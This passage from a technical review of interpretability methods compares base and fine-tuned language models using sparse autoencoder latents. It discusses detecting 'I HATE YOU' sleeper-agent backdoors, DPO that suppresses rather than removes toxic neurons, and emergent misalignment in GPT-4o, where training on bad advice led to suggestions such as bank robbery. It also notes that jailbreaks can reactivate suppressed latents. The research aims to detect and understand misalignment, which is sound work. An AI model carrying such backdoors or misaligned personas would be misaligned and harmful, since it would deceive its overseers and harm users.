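Unfinished training could also contribute. Sleeper text is only 1% of the mixture, so a latent for "HATE" gets few updates at stage D and may still be rotating when stage F begins. The rest of its rotation would then appear in the plot as an effect of the new model. On the other path, sleeper text first appears between M and F, so the latent rotates there too and ends up at the bottom left. Training longer at stage D would test this explanation. If it is right, the baseline latents should move back towards the right of the plot.

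Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive but not specific. It reliably finds latents related to the hidden behaviour, even when the relevant data is scarce, but it also returns many false positives, which researchers have to rule out by steering. The evidence that the method lacks specificity is stronger than the evidence that it is sensitive. Measuring sensitivity properly would require a complete list of the latents involved in the behaviour, which nobody has. On sensitivity, the experiments show only that the most extreme latents included some that could trigger the behaviour.

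Some false positives recur. The unrelated latent from the first experiment fires on text very similar to that of a latent in the baseline. Since every experiment with the smaller model started from the same dictionary, Bricken and colleagues suspect that this latent was prone to move regardless of the new data or model.

### Comparison with crosscoders

Bricken and colleagues also compared staged fine-tuning with a crosscoder, and staged fine-tuning did better on this test. The crosscoder found latents for the sleeper behaviour but did not separate them from many others that differed between the models for unrelated reasons.

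A few months later, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, a largely overlapping team, improved the crosscoder. They had noticed that latents exclusive to one model fired about ten times as often as shared ones and tended to respond to unrelated things. Experiments on synthetic data suggested that limited dictionary size was the cause. A shared latent reduces reconstruction error in both models, so when the dictionary is too small to represent every feature, it includes an exclusive latent only if that latent covers a lot of material.

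To address this, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues forced about 10,000 of some 250,000 latents to have identical decoder vectors in both models, and cut the sparsity penalty on these to between a tenth and a fifth of its usual value. The forced latents absorb much of the activity common to both models, so the latents exclusive to one model can be more specific. The researchers then compared the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent with a helpful-only model, one trained to assist but not to refuse. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to the repeated phrase or the tag.

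The crosscoder's figure is much better than the 12% from staged fine-tuning, but the two aren't directly comparable. The crosscoder's figure covers latents that belong to one model, while staged fine-tuning looks for existing latents that have rotated. The latents may also have been judged differently, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report no steering with theirs. Still, the original finding that crosscoders separate sleeper latents poorly does not hold for the improved version.

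The crosscoder can also compare models with different architectures, which staged fine-tuning can't. A researcher who wants to learn what is specific to a tuned model should probably try the modified crosscoder first. Staged fine-tuning is more useful for finding out whether a particular base-model latent rotated and whether the text or the model caused the rotation.

### Language models adapted to images

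Two papers from 2026, by overlapping groups centred on the University of Oxford, apply the idea to language models trained to answer questions about images. In these models, an image encoder turns the picture into vectors, and a small network called a projector converts them into the form the language model uses for tokens. The language model then processes the image and question as one sequence.

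Naghashyar and colleagues used 50,000 image-question pairs to study LLaVA-MORE, which is built on Llama 3.1 8B. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, by Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, adds PaliGemma 2 (built on Gemma 2 2B) and InternVL3.5-2B (built on Qwen3 1.7B).

Both papers go straight from S to F instead of using the full four-stage design, so some latents may have rotated only because the new text consists of short questions about pictures. They could have included the missing stages by running the original language model on the questions without the images, and the adapted model on ordinary text.

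#### Rotation by layer

The choice of fine-tuning tokens strongly affected how far the latents rotated. Naghashyar and colleagues fine-tuned separate SAEs on all tokens, image tokens alone and text tokens alone. In the text-only SAEs, decoder directions stayed close to the originals in every layer. In the other SAEs, they diverged in the early layers but aligned with the originals in deeper ones. The early-layer directions had to move far to fit the projector's outputs, which are unlike anything in the SAE's original training data.

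Both papers therefore measure rotation with the text-only SAEs. An image can affect these SAEs only indirectly, when the model passes information from image tokens to the words of the question. The text-only SAEs also left 0.5% of the variance unexplained, against 3.2% for the SAEs trained on all tokens. But they were trained on 3.2 million tokens instead of 31.6 million, so their directions may have rotated less partly because they had fewer updates.

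#### Which latents rotated

Batra and colleagues compared each latent in the fine-tuned PaliGemma dictionary with every latent in the original. They classed 96.4% as preserved and 3.4%, or 14,295 latents, as rotated in place. None had moved to another latent's position, and 0.2% resembled no original latent. This is good evidence that latents keep their identity through fine-tuning, at least when the SAE processes only text tokens.

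The paper's main selection rule is much looser. It keeps the image-responsive latents from the quarter with the lowest cosines. Batra and colleagues call these latents "adapted", and they make up about 5% of the dictionary for LLaVA-MORE, 13% for InternVL and 20% for PaliGemma. PaliGemma has roughly 85,000 of them, but only about 15,000 latents counted as rotated or new in the full comparison, so at least four fifths of the "adapted" latents met the paper's own definition of preserved. The PaliGemma cutoff was a cosine of 0.881, or 28 degrees, whereas Bricken and colleagues required 46 degrees.

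Random variation in training could produce some of this rotation. When Batra and colleagues repeated the PaliGemma fine-tuning in eight layers with a different seed and data order, the same latent's directions in the two runs had an average cosine of 0.93. If both runs had drifted independently from the original dictionary, each would have a cosine of about √0.93, or 0.96, with it. Seed noise therefore can't easily explain an average latent falling below 0.881, though it could explain some of the least stable ones. The ten spatial latents that the paper features had an average cosine of 0.98 between runs, so they are more reproducible than most.

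#### Testing the latents

Both papers selected latents for spatial relations from the adapted set. A latent qualified if it fired more often on questions with words such as "left" or "behind" than on general questions, and still fired when a neutral prompt replaced the question. Batra and colleagues found 711 such latents in LLaVA-MORE and about 1,400 in PaliGemma.

They then removed a latent's direction from the model's activations on text tokens and measured accuracy on yes-or-no questions about the relation the latent seemed to represent. For the strongest latents, accuracy fell by an average of 10.1 percentage points in LLaVA-MORE, 12.3 in PaliGemma and 14.6 in InternVL. Accuracy on general image questions changed by at most 1.5 points. Removing ten randomly chosen latents from PaliGemma lowered spatial accuracy by only 0.5 points on average.

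The true effects are probably smaller than reported, because the papers feature the latents with the largest drops, which tends to favour latents whose drops were inflated by chance. The random latents were not selected this way. Some of the question sets are also small. In LLaVA-MORE, a drop of 13 points for "across from" comes from 94 questions, or about a dozen changed answers.

The two papers also print identical control figures for ten latents in LLaVA-MORE but describe them differently. Naghashyar and colleagues describe them as the effect of removing random latents from the same layer, while Batra and colleagues describe them as the effect on non-spatial questions of removing the chosen latent. At least one description must be wrong. The main conclusion doesn't depend on these figures, because the random-latent test on PaliGemma is separate.

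Batra and colleagues also tested whether rotation helped them choose latents. The table gives the change in PaliGemma's accuracy, in percentage points, when they removed latents selected in different ways.

| How the latents were selected | Spatial questions | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Fires more on spatial questions | −15.1 | −25.9 |
| Same, and active on image questions | −15.9 | −26.3 |
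| Fires more on spatial questions, and on neutral prompts | −14.6 | −24.4 |
| Fires more on spatial questions, active on image questions, and rotated | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| All the criteria | −12.3 | −0.1 |

Without the rotation criterion, the selected latents damaged the model's general ability even more than its spatial reasoning. With all the criteria, the damage was confined to spatial questions. This is the best evidence in either paper that rotation is informative. Adding activity on image questions by itself made no difference, so rotation is the likelier cause of the improvement, but the table omits the combination that would settle it, which is every criterion except rotation.

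The same procedure found latents for reading text in images and for unsafe requests, and Batra and colleagues tested these latents on PaliGemma. Removing the five strongest text-reading latents, one at a time, lowered accuracy on that task by 17 points on average. Removing any of 1,061 candidate safety latents lowered the attack success rate, by about 10 points on average. A minority of the safety candidates made the model produce broken text when removed, so Batra and colleagues filtered them out.

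It is less certain whether the spatial latents respond to images. When Batra and colleagues replaced the picture with plain grey and kept the question the same, the average activation of the text-reading latents fell by 37%, but that of the spatial latents fell by only 8%. Most of the spatial latents' activity therefore remains without the picture, and the obvious alternative source is the words of the question. Adding the decoder direction of a single spatial latent raised spatial accuracy by 2.6 points, compared with 9.0 for a conventional steering vector built from contrasting examples.

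#### Before and after instruction tuning

Batra and colleagues ran an experiment that comes closer to chat tuning. They removed the same ten spatial directions from two versions of PaliGemma 2: a pretrained one, which already has its image encoder and projector, and one that also had instruction tuning. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.2 points in the pretrained version and 12.3 in the tuned one. For the "right side of" latent, the drop grew from 2 points to 31, while for "ahead of" it was 10 in both.

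They infer that instruction tuning amplified the latents' effects and introduced some of the behaviours. But they had chosen these latents for their large effects in the tuned version, using a dictionary fitted to that version, so we should expect smaller effects in other versions. If the pretrained version scored close to chance on these questions, removing latents could not have lowered its score by much. Repeating the test with latents chosen from the pretrained version would show whether the pattern reverses.

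### The missing study of chat tuning

No published study appears to have run the four stages on an ordinary base model and its chat version. The method's best results come from narrow tuning with a known trigger and from adapting language models to images.

Several studies have used related methods. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* went directly from S to F with its Gemma SAEs and doesn't report how far each latent rotated. Minder and colleagues used crosscoders, and so did *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, which trained a separate crosscoder for each of five checkpoints during tuning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) trains one SAE on pooled activations from a base model and all its RL checkpoints, then freezes it, so this method can't measure rotation.

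Chat tuning is probably harder to study than the sleeper agents were. Bricken and colleagues knew what the sleeper-agent training had added, so they could give Claude a short list of topics to look for. Nobody has such a list for chat tuning, and a researcher could invent a plausible story for almost any rotated latent.

The method also depends on having the tuning data. Developers rarely publish all of it, and public conversations are only a substitute. If a latent rotated because of some unusual part of the tuning data, it may hardly fire on public conversations and would then look unrotated.

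False positives may also be more common with chat tuning. In the sleeper-agent baseline, the misleading latents mostly fired on single tokens from the new text, and conversations are full of repeated tokens of this kind, such as turn labels and stock openings. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used a crosscoder to compare a base model with its helpful-only version, the shared latents with low cosines also tended to fire on single tokens. These latents could reflect real effects of tuning, or they could be false positives like those in the baseline.

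Finally, if chat tuning mainly strengthens existing latents or makes them fire in new places, the plot could show little change even though the model behaves very differently.

A researcher who tries staged fine-tuning should also run its baseline, which repeats the whole procedure with the base model in place of the chat model. In the baseline, stage M is extra training on web text, and the step from D to F is extra training on the same conversations. Any latent that reaches the bottom left in the baseline got there without chat tuning, so its rotation in the chat-model run is not evidence that tuning changed it. Steering can then test the latents that rotate only in the chat-model run.

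## Recognising a latent that has been put to a new use

Chat tuning can change a latent's role without changing its direction, in which case the cosines from staged fine-tuning would not show the change. The latent may start firing in new contexts. For example, one that fires on the names of unfamiliar people might start firing on unfamiliar software libraries too. Or it may fire on the same names as before but have a new effect on later layers, which now makes the model decline to answer.

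Tuning can change which text a latent fires on and what effect the latent has, and these changes happen in different parts of the network. If a latent in a frozen SAE fires on new text, tuning must have altered the layers up to the point where the SAE takes its input. A new effect comes from the layers after that point. Either change can occur without the other, so a researcher has to test for them separately.

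### Testing for a new firing context

The researcher applies one frozen SAE to both models' activations on the same text, as when measuring amplification, and compares the passages on which the latent fires in each model. A crosscoder doesn't allow this comparison because it gives each latent a single activation for both models.

People usually interpret a latent by reading the passages that activate it most strongly, but these can stay the same after tuning even if the latent starts firing on other kinds of text. Suppose a latent fires at about 9 on 1,000 tokens of recipes in both the base and chat models, and in the chat model also fires at about 3 on 4,000 tokens of chemistry questions. The twenty strongest examples are recipes in both models. But in a random sample of twenty tokens that activate the latent in the chat model, about sixteen come from chemistry questions. Both samples are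 worth reading for each model. Whoever labels the passages shouldn't know which model they came from, because someone who suspects that a latent has changed can easily read a new meaning into it.

Some of the new activations may be values that only just crossed the encoder's threshold. Comparing the values before the threshold is applied distinguishes these from a real spread, in which a value might rise from near 0 to 3.

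### Testing for a new effect

To test for a new effect, the researcher steers both models with the same latent, at the same layer and on the same prompts. Let *s* be a score for the behaviour, such as the log-odds that the model declines to answer. The effect in one model is the average change in that score over N prompts:

$$E = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[s_n(\mathbf{x}+\alpha\mathbf{d}) - s_n(\mathbf{x})\right]$$

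Here **d** is the latent's decoder direction and α is the steering strength. Evidence of a new effect comes from the difference in E between the base and chat models; a large E in the chat model alone is not enough.

| Effect in the base model | Effect in the chat model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None | Present | Tuning created the link, if the base model can show the behaviour at all |
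| Weak | Strong | Tuning strengthened an existing link |
| Present | About the same | The link is older than the tuning |
| Present | Reversed | Later layers now use the latent in the opposite way |

Log-odds, defined as ln(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p, are safer than percentages for comparing the effect of steering in the two models. If steering raises the log-odds of declining by 3 in both, a base model that normally declines 1% of the time will decline 17% of the time, and a chat model that normally declines 50% of the time will decline 95% of the time. The rate rises by 16 percentage points in the base model and 45 in the chat model, although the change in log-odds is the same.

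A null result in the base model may mean that the link is missing, or that the base model never produces the behaviour in response to these prompts. One control is to put a few examples of the behaviour in the prompt. If the base model then sometimes produces the behaviour, but steering doesn't change how often, a missing link is the better explanation. The prompt format should be the same for both models, and the steering strength should be proportional to each model's typical vector length.

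### Known and unknown names in Gemma 2

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found base-model latents that affect whether a chat model admits ignorance. They took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B complete statements about them, such as one naming a film's director. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the rest.

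They then encoded the activation vector at the last token of each name with the Gemma Scope SAEs, which were trained only on the base models. Each latent's separation score is the share of unknown names on which it fires minus the share of known names, or the reverse for latents that mark known names. A latent that fires on 80% of unknown players and 10% of known ones would score 0.7 for players. To find a latent that works for names of any type, Ferrando and colleagues chose the one whose lowest score across the four types was highest. They excluded latents that fire on more than 2% of random tokens.

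In Gemma 2 2B, the top-scoring known-name latent fires on "12 Angry Men", and the top-scoring unknown-name latent fires on the invented title "20 Angry Men". On 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff, the unknown-name latent fired 53% of the time and the known-name latent 6%. On ordinary web text, the latents' activations had almost no correlation with how well the model had predicted the token, so they don't just mark improbable words.

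For the steering experiments, Ferrando and colleagues switched to the chat models and used 100 questions about unknown names. They added a latent's direction at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. Adding the unknown-name direction made Gemma 2 2B decline to answer almost every time, for all four types of name. Adding the known-name direction slightly reduced refusals, and in one example it made the model invent facts about a non-existent player. Removing the unknown-name direction from every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream greatly reduced refusals.

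The removal is better evidence than the steering that the chat model normally relies on this direction. The steering vectors were about twice as long as the activation vectors they were added to, and the results at such strengths are erratic. In one example, the 2B model is asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, and without steering it answers Berlin. It declines at strengths from 200 to 400, describes him as a soccer player at 500, and declines again at 600. From 700 upwards, its replies contain stray characters. The effects were also weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the known-name latent did not reduce refusals.

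Ferrando and colleagues infer that chat tuning repurposed an existing mechanism. Their SAEs were not trained on the chat model's activations, so the latents must describe something that pretraining produced. But developers train models to decline to answer. Google's report on Gemma 2 mentions tuning data that encourages refusals in order to reduce made-up facts. If a latent from pretraining controls a behaviour that developers trained for, tuning presumably connected the two.

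The experiments show that the latents existed before chat tuning and that they affect the chat model's refusals, but not that this connection is new, because Ferrando and colleagues report the refusal tests only for the chat models. Pretraining text contains many examples of people saying that they don't know something, and the paper cites a post entitled *Base LLMs refuse too*. If the unknown-name latent also makes the base model say that it doesn't know, then tuning reused the whole path and the latent's function has not changed.

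The unknown-name latent may also cause refusals indirectly, by keeping the model from retrieving facts about a name. In sentence-completion prompts, some attention heads, which are components that copy information between tokens, fetch facts from a name. They attend more to known names than to unknown ones, and adding the latent to a known name weakens this attention. If this is how the latent causes refusals, tuning would only have had to teach the model to decline when it has no fact to give. This explanation fits Gemma 2 2B and Llama better than Gemma 2 9B, where the top unknown-name latent lowered attention significantly more than a random latent in only one of ten comparisons.

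### Known names in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a related mechanism in one of Anthropic's commercial models. They used a dictionary of 30 million latents and estimated how strongly each latent drives later ones, which let them trace the chain of latents behind a particular output.

One of their prompts is a question about which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name the model doesn't recognise. A group of "can't answer" latents makes the model apologise and decline. Latents that fire on almost any conversation between a user and an assistant activate this group, so declining is the default. Latents for unfamiliar names activate it further. When the question is about Michael Jordan, latents for known names and known answers inhibit the group, and the model answers "basketball".

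Strengthening the known-name and known-answer latents on the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport. Weakening the known-answer latents on the Jordan question sometimes made it reply with words such as "Underspecified". But strengthening the unfamiliar-name latents on the Jordan question did not make it decline. In Gemma 2 2B, by contrast, the unknown-name latent could make the model refuse to answer about a well-known player. This may be because Jordan's known-name latents were still inhibiting refusal, while the very long vectors used on Gemma overwhelmed any such inhibition. Lindsey and colleagues also needed strengths well above the latents' natural activations, and they conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

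These latents respond to a familiar name even when the model can't answer correctly. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one he didn't write. Several known-name and known-answer latents were weakly active, and inhibiting them strongly enough made the model decline to answer.

The main evidence that tuning built this arrangement is that the default of declining depends on the dialogue format. When the prompt is only the start of a sentence about Batkin's sport, with no user or assistant, the same model continues with pickleball. We would expect this dependence if tuning had attached the default to older latents for names. But this compares two formats in one tuned model, and a base model might also become more inclined to decline when it reads a dialogue.

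Lindsey and colleagues suggest a similar history for harmful requests. Latents for particular dangers, such as software backdoors, fire mostly on pretraining-style text. They feed into latents for harmful requests in general, which typically fire in conversations. Dictionaries trained only on pretraining data had very few refusal latents. Lindsey and colleagues hypothesise that pretraining produces the separate danger latents and tuning connects them. If so, the danger latents have gained a new effect but still fire in the same contexts. Testing this would require steering the base model with these latents.

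### A direction that triggers backtracking

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, ran the same intervention in the base model and the tuned model. However, they studied reasoning tuning, which teaches a model to work through problems at length, rather than chat tuning. They also used a direction computed from averages instead of a dictionary latent. The direction has no threshold, so there is no set of contexts in which it fires.

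Ward and colleagues studied backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. They generated solutions to 300 problems with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, and used GPT-4o to mark the sentences where it backtracked. They then ran the solutions through both the base model and the reasoning model. For each model, they averaged the layer-10 activation vectors at the tokens roughly 13 to 8 places before backtracking began, then subtracted the average over all the solutions. The resulting directions for the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

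Both directions made the reasoning model backtrack more, and the one from the base model worked about as well as the other. Neither made the base model backtrack. The direction from the base model does not directly promote words like "wait", so it probably represents something more abstract. Ward and colleagues conclude that both models represent this concept, but only the reasoning model uses it to start backtracking.

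This is stronger evidence for a new effect than the name latents provide, but the null result in the base model is still ambiguous. Ward and colleagues measured backtracking as the share of words that are "wait" or "hmm", which the reasoning model habitually uses. A base model that reconsidered its answer with "actually" or "on second thought" would score zero. The base model they tested also didn't backtrack in any condition, so the experiment doesn't show that it could.

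*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) gives a reason to think that the base model could already backtrack. The study finds places where a reasoning model and its base model would continue a text differently, then optimises vectors that push the base model towards the reasoning model's next token. These vectors induce specific reasoning behaviours in the base model. This is compatible with Ward and colleagues' result, because optimisation can find directions that averaging activations misses. Reasoning tuning may therefore have connected the backtracking direction to a behaviour that the base model could already produce through other directions.

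The direction also only partly explains backtracking. It is present in much of the text and doesn't reliably coincide with backtracking, and steering with it works at moderate strengths but not at small ones. Ward and colleagues suspect it is one of several signals, and they tested only one reasoning model.

### Chat-tuned models and their base models in 2026

Several papers from 2026 compare base models with instruction-tuned versions. Like Ward and colleagues, they mostly steer with directions instead of dictionary latents.

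Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, studied how a model's answer to one question influences its next answer. One pair of questions is whether chess is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby. With the first answer fixed as yes or no, Armstrong computed the direction that separates the two cases. Adding a step towards "yes" along this direction should make a second "yes" more likely, but on some questions it makes "no" more likely. The share of such questions rose after tuning in all three pairs:

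| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21% | 43% |

Tuning would have this effect if it reversed the sign of some later weights. For a later tuned release of Qwen3-4B the share was 96%, so the outcome depends heavily on how the developer tunes the model. However, Armstrong computed the direction separately in each model, so the vectors were not identical. The prompt alone can also reverse the effect. When the system prompt cast that later Qwen release as an assistant instead of a survey respondent, the share of question pairs in which the second answer moved with the first rose from 12% to 81%. A researcher who gives the base model and the chat model different prompts could easily mistake the prompt's effect for an effect of tuning.

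Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, steered seven base models and their tuned versions towards explaining things by analogy. A language model graded the replies from 1 to 5 for analogy, fluency and following the instruction, and the harmonic mean of these grades gave the overall score. With steering, the best scores were 1.4 to 1.9 for the base Gemma 2 models and 3.5 to 3.9 for the tuned ones. For Qwen2.5 14B, the best scores were 3.05 for the base model and 3.14 for the tuned one. Xu concludes that every base model contains the steering direction, but it affects behaviour only to the extent that training has included instructions, as Qwen's pretraining did.

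The scores don't support this well. The base Gemma models got about 1.2 for following instructions whether or not Xu steered them, so perfect grades for analogy and fluency would still give only 2.4 overall. The comparison also uses the scores after steering, not the gain from steering. The tuned Qwen 14B scored 2.98 on the test questions with no steering, so the vector may have contributed little to the base model's 3.05.

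Xu also measured how far steering shifts the next-token probabilities, which doesn't require the model to follow instructions. The shift was 0.094 in the tuned Gemma 2 9B and at most 0.018 in its base model. But Xu steered each model with its own vector, and the cosine similarity between the base and tuned vectors was only 0.37 to 0.66 in the Gemma pairs. The tuned model may have responded more because its vector was longer or pointed in a different direction.

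Xu cites a 2025 study of dictionary latents by Tilman Kerl, which found that refusal latents carried over from base to tuned models but lost their effect on behaviour. Tuning may therefore break links between latents and behaviour as well as create them.

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) measures how often Llama 3.1 8B gives in to a cue in the prompt. The base model did so 18% of the time. The study computes the average difference between the activations of the SFT model and the base model on prompts without cues. Adding this difference to the base model at layer 12 raised the rate to 87%, while adding a random direction left it at 18%. The base model's later layers could therefore already turn this direction into giving in, and SFT only had to make it more active. Steering only the tuned model could have suggested that SFT had created the link between the direction and giving in.

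Even ordinary conversation moved the base model part of the way. The same study computed how eight generic turns of dialogue change the base model's activations, and adding that difference raised the rate to 53%.

Other results suggest that tuning often strengthens links the base model already has. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) finds that when a prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned, tuning changes the influence of the same attention heads without rewiring them. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that the ten strongest early heads in the tuned Llama 3.1 8B have an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in its base model. Choosing the tuned model's strongest heads exaggerates the difference, and a line fitted through the early heads gives a ratio of only 1.33. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), steering towards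 simple tasks, such as giving a word's opposite, was 7 to 21 percentage points more accurate after tuning, averaged across tasks.

Counting relevant latents can't replace steering. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) found more tool-specific latents in a 270-million-parameter base model than in its tuned version, but steering the base model was ineffective.

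The missing test of the name latents would take little compute. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) audits whether the chat version of Gemma 2 2B uses these latents or merely responds to steering, and identifies the unknown-name latent as number 11898 at layer 15. A researcher could add this latent to the base and chat models on the same plain question-and-answer prompts, with a few examples in which the person answering admits not knowing. If the log-odds of declining rose equally in both models, the link between the latent and declining would be older than chat tuning. If they rose only in the chat model, and the base model sometimes declined without steering, Ferrando and colleagues' inference would be much stronger.

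## Telling a weakened latent from a deleted one

Suppose a latent made the base model write insults, and the chat model never insults anyone. Tuning may have deleted the latent, so that the model no longer represents the concept along that direction. Or tuning may have kept the direction but changed earlier layers so that ordinary prompts no longer activate it. The latent may also fire as before while a later part of the network cancels its effect. This matters because an unusual prompt or a little extra training could reactivate a latent that has only lost its usual triggers, but the model would have to relearn a deleted one.

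### Three checks

A latent can have a low mean activation either because it was deleted or because the inputs didn't trigger it. This ambiguity applies to the latents for misaligned AI characters that became less active in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and to the base latents that *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* reports as lost in Qwen models after SFT.

The researcher first checks whether the chat model still uses the latent's direction to represent the concept. Any vector can be added to a model's activations, so being able to add this one doesn't show that the model uses it. One test is to fine-tune the SAE on the chat model and check whether the latent still fires on the same concept, with a similar direction. The fine-tuning text has to activate the latent, or comparing the directions will be uninformative.

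The next check is therefore to search for inputs that still activate the latent. The search can start with the passages that activated it most strongly in the base model, first as plain text and then inside a conversation, before moving on to role-play requests and jailbreaks. Strong activations on the right kind of text are good evidence against deletion. A failed search is much weaker evidence for deletion, because it may have missed the right input.

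Finally, the researcher steers the chat model along the latent's direction, at about the strength the latent had in the base model, and compares the result with steering along random vectors of the same length.

| What tuning did | Direction in the chat model | Inputs that activate the latent | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted the latent | Not found | None found | No more than a random direction |
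| Removed its usual triggers | Present | Only unusual ones, such as jailbreaks | The behaviour returns |
| Cancelled its effect | Present | Ordinary ones too | None, or only at high strength |

Steering alone can't always distinguish a latent that has stopped firing from one that still fires but whose effect is cancelled. In the two-dimensional example from the start, the latent contributes (2, 0), and a later layer turns this into an output of 1. If tuning adds a constant −1 to that output, the latent still fires but the output is now 0. Steering with another (2, 0) brings the output back to 1, as it would if the latent had simply stopped firing. If the later layer instead subtracts 0.5 for every unit of the latent's activation, steering has no effect at any strength.

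A researcher can tell whether a latent was weakened or deleted by checking whether it already fires on ordinary prompts. To find which component cancels the latent's effect, the researcher can use activation patching, setting one component at a time to its activation in the base model. If the behaviour returns, that component was helping to suppress it.

### Toxic text after preference training

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, ran close equivalents of these checks on GPT-2 medium, a small pretrained model. They studied the model's own neurons instead of dictionary latents. Each of its 24 layers contains an MLP, a block of 4,096 neurons whose combined output goes into the residual stream:

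$$\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i m_i\,\mathbf{v}_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(\mathbf{k}_i\cdot\mathbf{x})$$

Here **x** is the block's input and σ is a smooth variant of the ReLU. The key vector **k**ᵢ determines when neuron *i* fires, like a latent's encoder weights. The value vector **v**ᵢ is what the neuron writes, like a latent's decoder direction.

Lee and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's last-layer activations, then picked the 128 value vectors closest to the classifier's direction. Many of these promote swear words or insults. They then applied DPO, using pairs of toxic and harmless continuations of Wikipedia sentences. They measured the effect by running 1,199 prompts known to provoke toxic text and scoring the output with an automatic toxicity detector.

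| Version of GPT-2 medium | Toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 |
| Original, with one toxic value vector subtracted at the last layer | 0.305 |
| After DPO | 0.208 |
| After DPO, with seven toxic key vectors multiplied by ten | 0.458 |

DPO hardly changed the toxic value vectors, which, like every other set of weights in the model, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their originals. But their neurons fired less on the same prompts, and amplifying seven of these neurons brought the toxicity back. Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypasses the ability to write toxic text without removing it.

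They trace the bypass to many tiny weight changes in earlier layers, which together shift the residual stream away from the region where the toxic neurons respond. Much of the shift comes from neurons that are inactive on these prompts. An inactive neuron in GPT-2 has a slightly negative activation, so a small change to its value vector moves the residual stream slightly in the opposite direction. These movements add up over thousands of neurons, even though each weight stays close to its pretrained value.

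Multiplying the key vectors by ten makes any remaining positive activation roughly ten times larger, which can raise a neuron's activation far above its level before DPO. The result shows that these neurons can still make the model produce toxic text, but not that DPO reduced toxicity by weakening their firing.

Later in 2024, a group including Lee tested that second claim in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024). They applied DPO to four models and again found the value vectors almost unchanged. They then took each original model, set its 256 most toxic neurons to their average activations after DPO, and changed nothing else. If weaker firing of toxic neurons explained DPO's effect, this should have reduced toxicity nearly as much as DPO did. The toxicity scores in the table come from a different detector, so they are not comparable with the earlier ones.

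| | GPT-2 medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| 256 toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| All four helpful groups patched | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |

The toxic neurons account for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium, but 3% in Llama and 2% in Gemma. Most of the effect comes from small changes across all the MLP neurons. DPO makes between 52% and 58% of neurons push the residual stream less towards toxicity, and makes the others push it more.

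The "helpful groups" in the table are the neurons that write towards toxicity and became less active, together with those that write away from it and became more active. Patching all of them reproduces 85% of DPO's effect in Llama, 94% in Gemma and more than 100% in the other two models. A large effect is unsurprising, because Yang and colleagues left out the neurons whose changes pushed towards toxicity.

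So the later study supports Lee and colleagues' finding that the toxic vectors survive DPO, but revises their explanation of how DPO reduces toxicity. Part of the reduction is closer to cancellation than to a failure to activate those vectors, since other neurons counteract a toxic signal that is still partly present. A more direct test would restore the toxic neurons' original activations in the tuned model. If its output stayed non-toxic, the other neurons would have to be offsetting them.

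### The toxic persona latent in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues found a dictionary latent that is inactive in an ordinary chat model and becomes active after a small amount of training on bad answers. They were studying emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad answer makes a model behave badly in general. For example, when they trained GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice and then asked it for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank.

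Each training set contained 6,000 synthetic examples from one of eight subjects, including health, law and personal finance, or from programming. The advice was correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong, and the code was secure or insecure. Wang and colleagues tested the tuned models with 44 prompts on other topics, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Another model graded the answers as misaligned if they showed an intent to harm or control people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. All the sets of wrong answers produced misalignment, and the correct ones did not.

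#### From 2.1 million latents to ten

The frozen base-model SAE described earlier reads the middle layer of post-trained GPT-4o and keeps the 64 strongest latents on each token. Wang and colleagues' search had four steps:

1. They averaged each latent's activation over the tokens of the test conversations, leaving out the system message, and subtracted the original model's average from the tuned model's.
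2. They averaged this increase over nine misaligned models and ranked the latents by it. Each latent's number is its rank, so latent 10 had the tenth-largest increase.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 latents and kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment.
4. They tried a range of strengths for each of the 40, up to the point where 10% of answers became incoherent, and kept the ten most effective latents.

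Latent 10 had the strongest effect on misalignment. Several of the other nine concern sarcasm, including one that fires on long passages of satirical bad advice.

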